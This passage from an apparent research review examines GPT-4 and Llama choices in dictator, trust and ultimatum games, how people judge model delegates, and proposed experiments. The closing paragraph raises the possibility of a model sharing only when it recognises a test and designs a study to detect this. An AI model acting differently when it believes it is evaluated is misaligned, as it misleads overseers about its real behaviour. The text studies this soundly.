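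The argument against attributing values to a model is that a fitted utility function only summarises behaviour. Water flows downhill as if it wanted to be lower, and a formula based on that idea would predict its path very well. Wang and colleagues make the same point about the programs they fitted to rock-paper-scissors play. They chose the programs for predicting moves, and the programs may not match what actually caused those moves. An own-payoff weight of 0.5 is particularly weak evidence of values because it fits any gift in the dictator game.

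GPT-4's choices in different roles also don't fit a single motive. As dictator, it left both players with the same amount. As banker, it most often returned $100 of $150, which left the investor with three times as much as the banker. As responder, it often accepted an offer of $1 out of $100. A concern for equality fits the dictator's choice but not the other two, and a concern for the partner's payoff doesn't explain why the dictator gave exactly half. A list of respectable answers, such as "split evenly", "repay the loan and share the profit" and "a dollar is better than nothing", fits all three choices.

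Sensitivity to prompts is weaker evidence against a model having values than it seems. One word in the prompt cut Llama's average gift by more than half, but an actor can also play a miser without becoming one. The more important question is whether a single motive explains the choices the assistant makes without such prompting. On present evidence, a tendency to give approved answers explains them better than concern for the other player does.

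### Whether people are the right standard

A model that simulates people should match what they do, but the human average may be the wrong target for a model that acts on someone's behalf. In Niszczota and Antoniou's first experiment, half of the 1,153 British participants judged a human dictator and the other half judged a language model to which a person had delegated the decision. Both groups rated the even split as the most appropriate. A delegate that copied MobLab's average would give $26, well short of an even split, while GPT-4 would split the money evenly.

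Participants found the model less acceptable than a person even when it met the norm. They rated its decision lower for eight of the eleven splits, including the even split, where the gap was about 0.2 points on a scale from −1 to 1. They therefore objected partly to the delegation itself. The penalty was larger for splits that favoured the dictator than for those that favoured the recipient, so people seem to mind a delegate's selfishness more than its generosity.

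Generosity may not win people over either. In the second experiment, 1,505 Americans judged how appropriate it was to reject an ultimatum offer. They found it more acceptable to reject a model's offer than a person's, but the difference was clear only when the offer was above half. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* that models that acted fairly overcame people's reluctance to cooperate with machines, but models that acted selfishly or altruistically did not.

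These studies measure what the public considers appropriate, which may not be what the person delegating wants. Someone who asks a chatbot to divide their own money might reasonably want to be consulted before it gives half away. Being more prosocial than people can therefore be good or bad, depending on whether the model is predicting a choice, recommending one or making it for somebody else.

### Experiments that would separate the readings

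A version of the glubbing experiment could separate the effect of what other players do from the effect of what they think is right, using an unfamiliar division game. Researchers could tell a model in one session that most players give 20 of 100 points but think 40 is right, and in another that most give 40 but think 20 is right. A model that follows behaviour should give 20 and then 40, one that follows norms should give 40 and then 20, and one with a fixed disposition should give about the same amount both times.

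Changing the price of giving would show what kind of disposition it is. Zhang and colleagues already included dictator games in which each unit given was worth a quarter of a unit or four units to the recipient, though they used them to test their internal adjustment. With $100 to divide, three motives that all allow a $50 gift in the ordinary game predict very different gifts:

| Value to the recipient of each dollar given | Always hand over half | Equalise the final payoffs | Maximise the total |
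|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | $50 | $80 | $0 |
| $1 | $50 | $50 | Any amount |
| $4 | $50 | $20 | $100 |

To find out when the even split appears, researchers could give the same games to a base model and to saved versions from each stage of its post-training. They could have the base model complete both "the participant gave" and "a decent person would give". If it almost always gave $50 for "a decent person" but not for "the participant", it would have learned the norm from its training text. If unprompted play moved from the "participant" answer to the "decent person" answer during training on human preferences, that stage would have made the norm the assistant's default.

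To find out whether a model shares because it recognizes a test, researchers need a division that doesn't look like a game. For example, an AI agent working on a long task could have a limited computing budget, and another agent could need part of it. Giving some away would make the first agent less likely to finish, so sharing would have a real downside even though nobody can pay the model. Researchers could then present the same budget, needs and consequences to the same model as an explicit economic game. A model that shared half in the game but little in the working task would be reacting to the test. If it shared half in both, its behavior would be much harder to explain that way.
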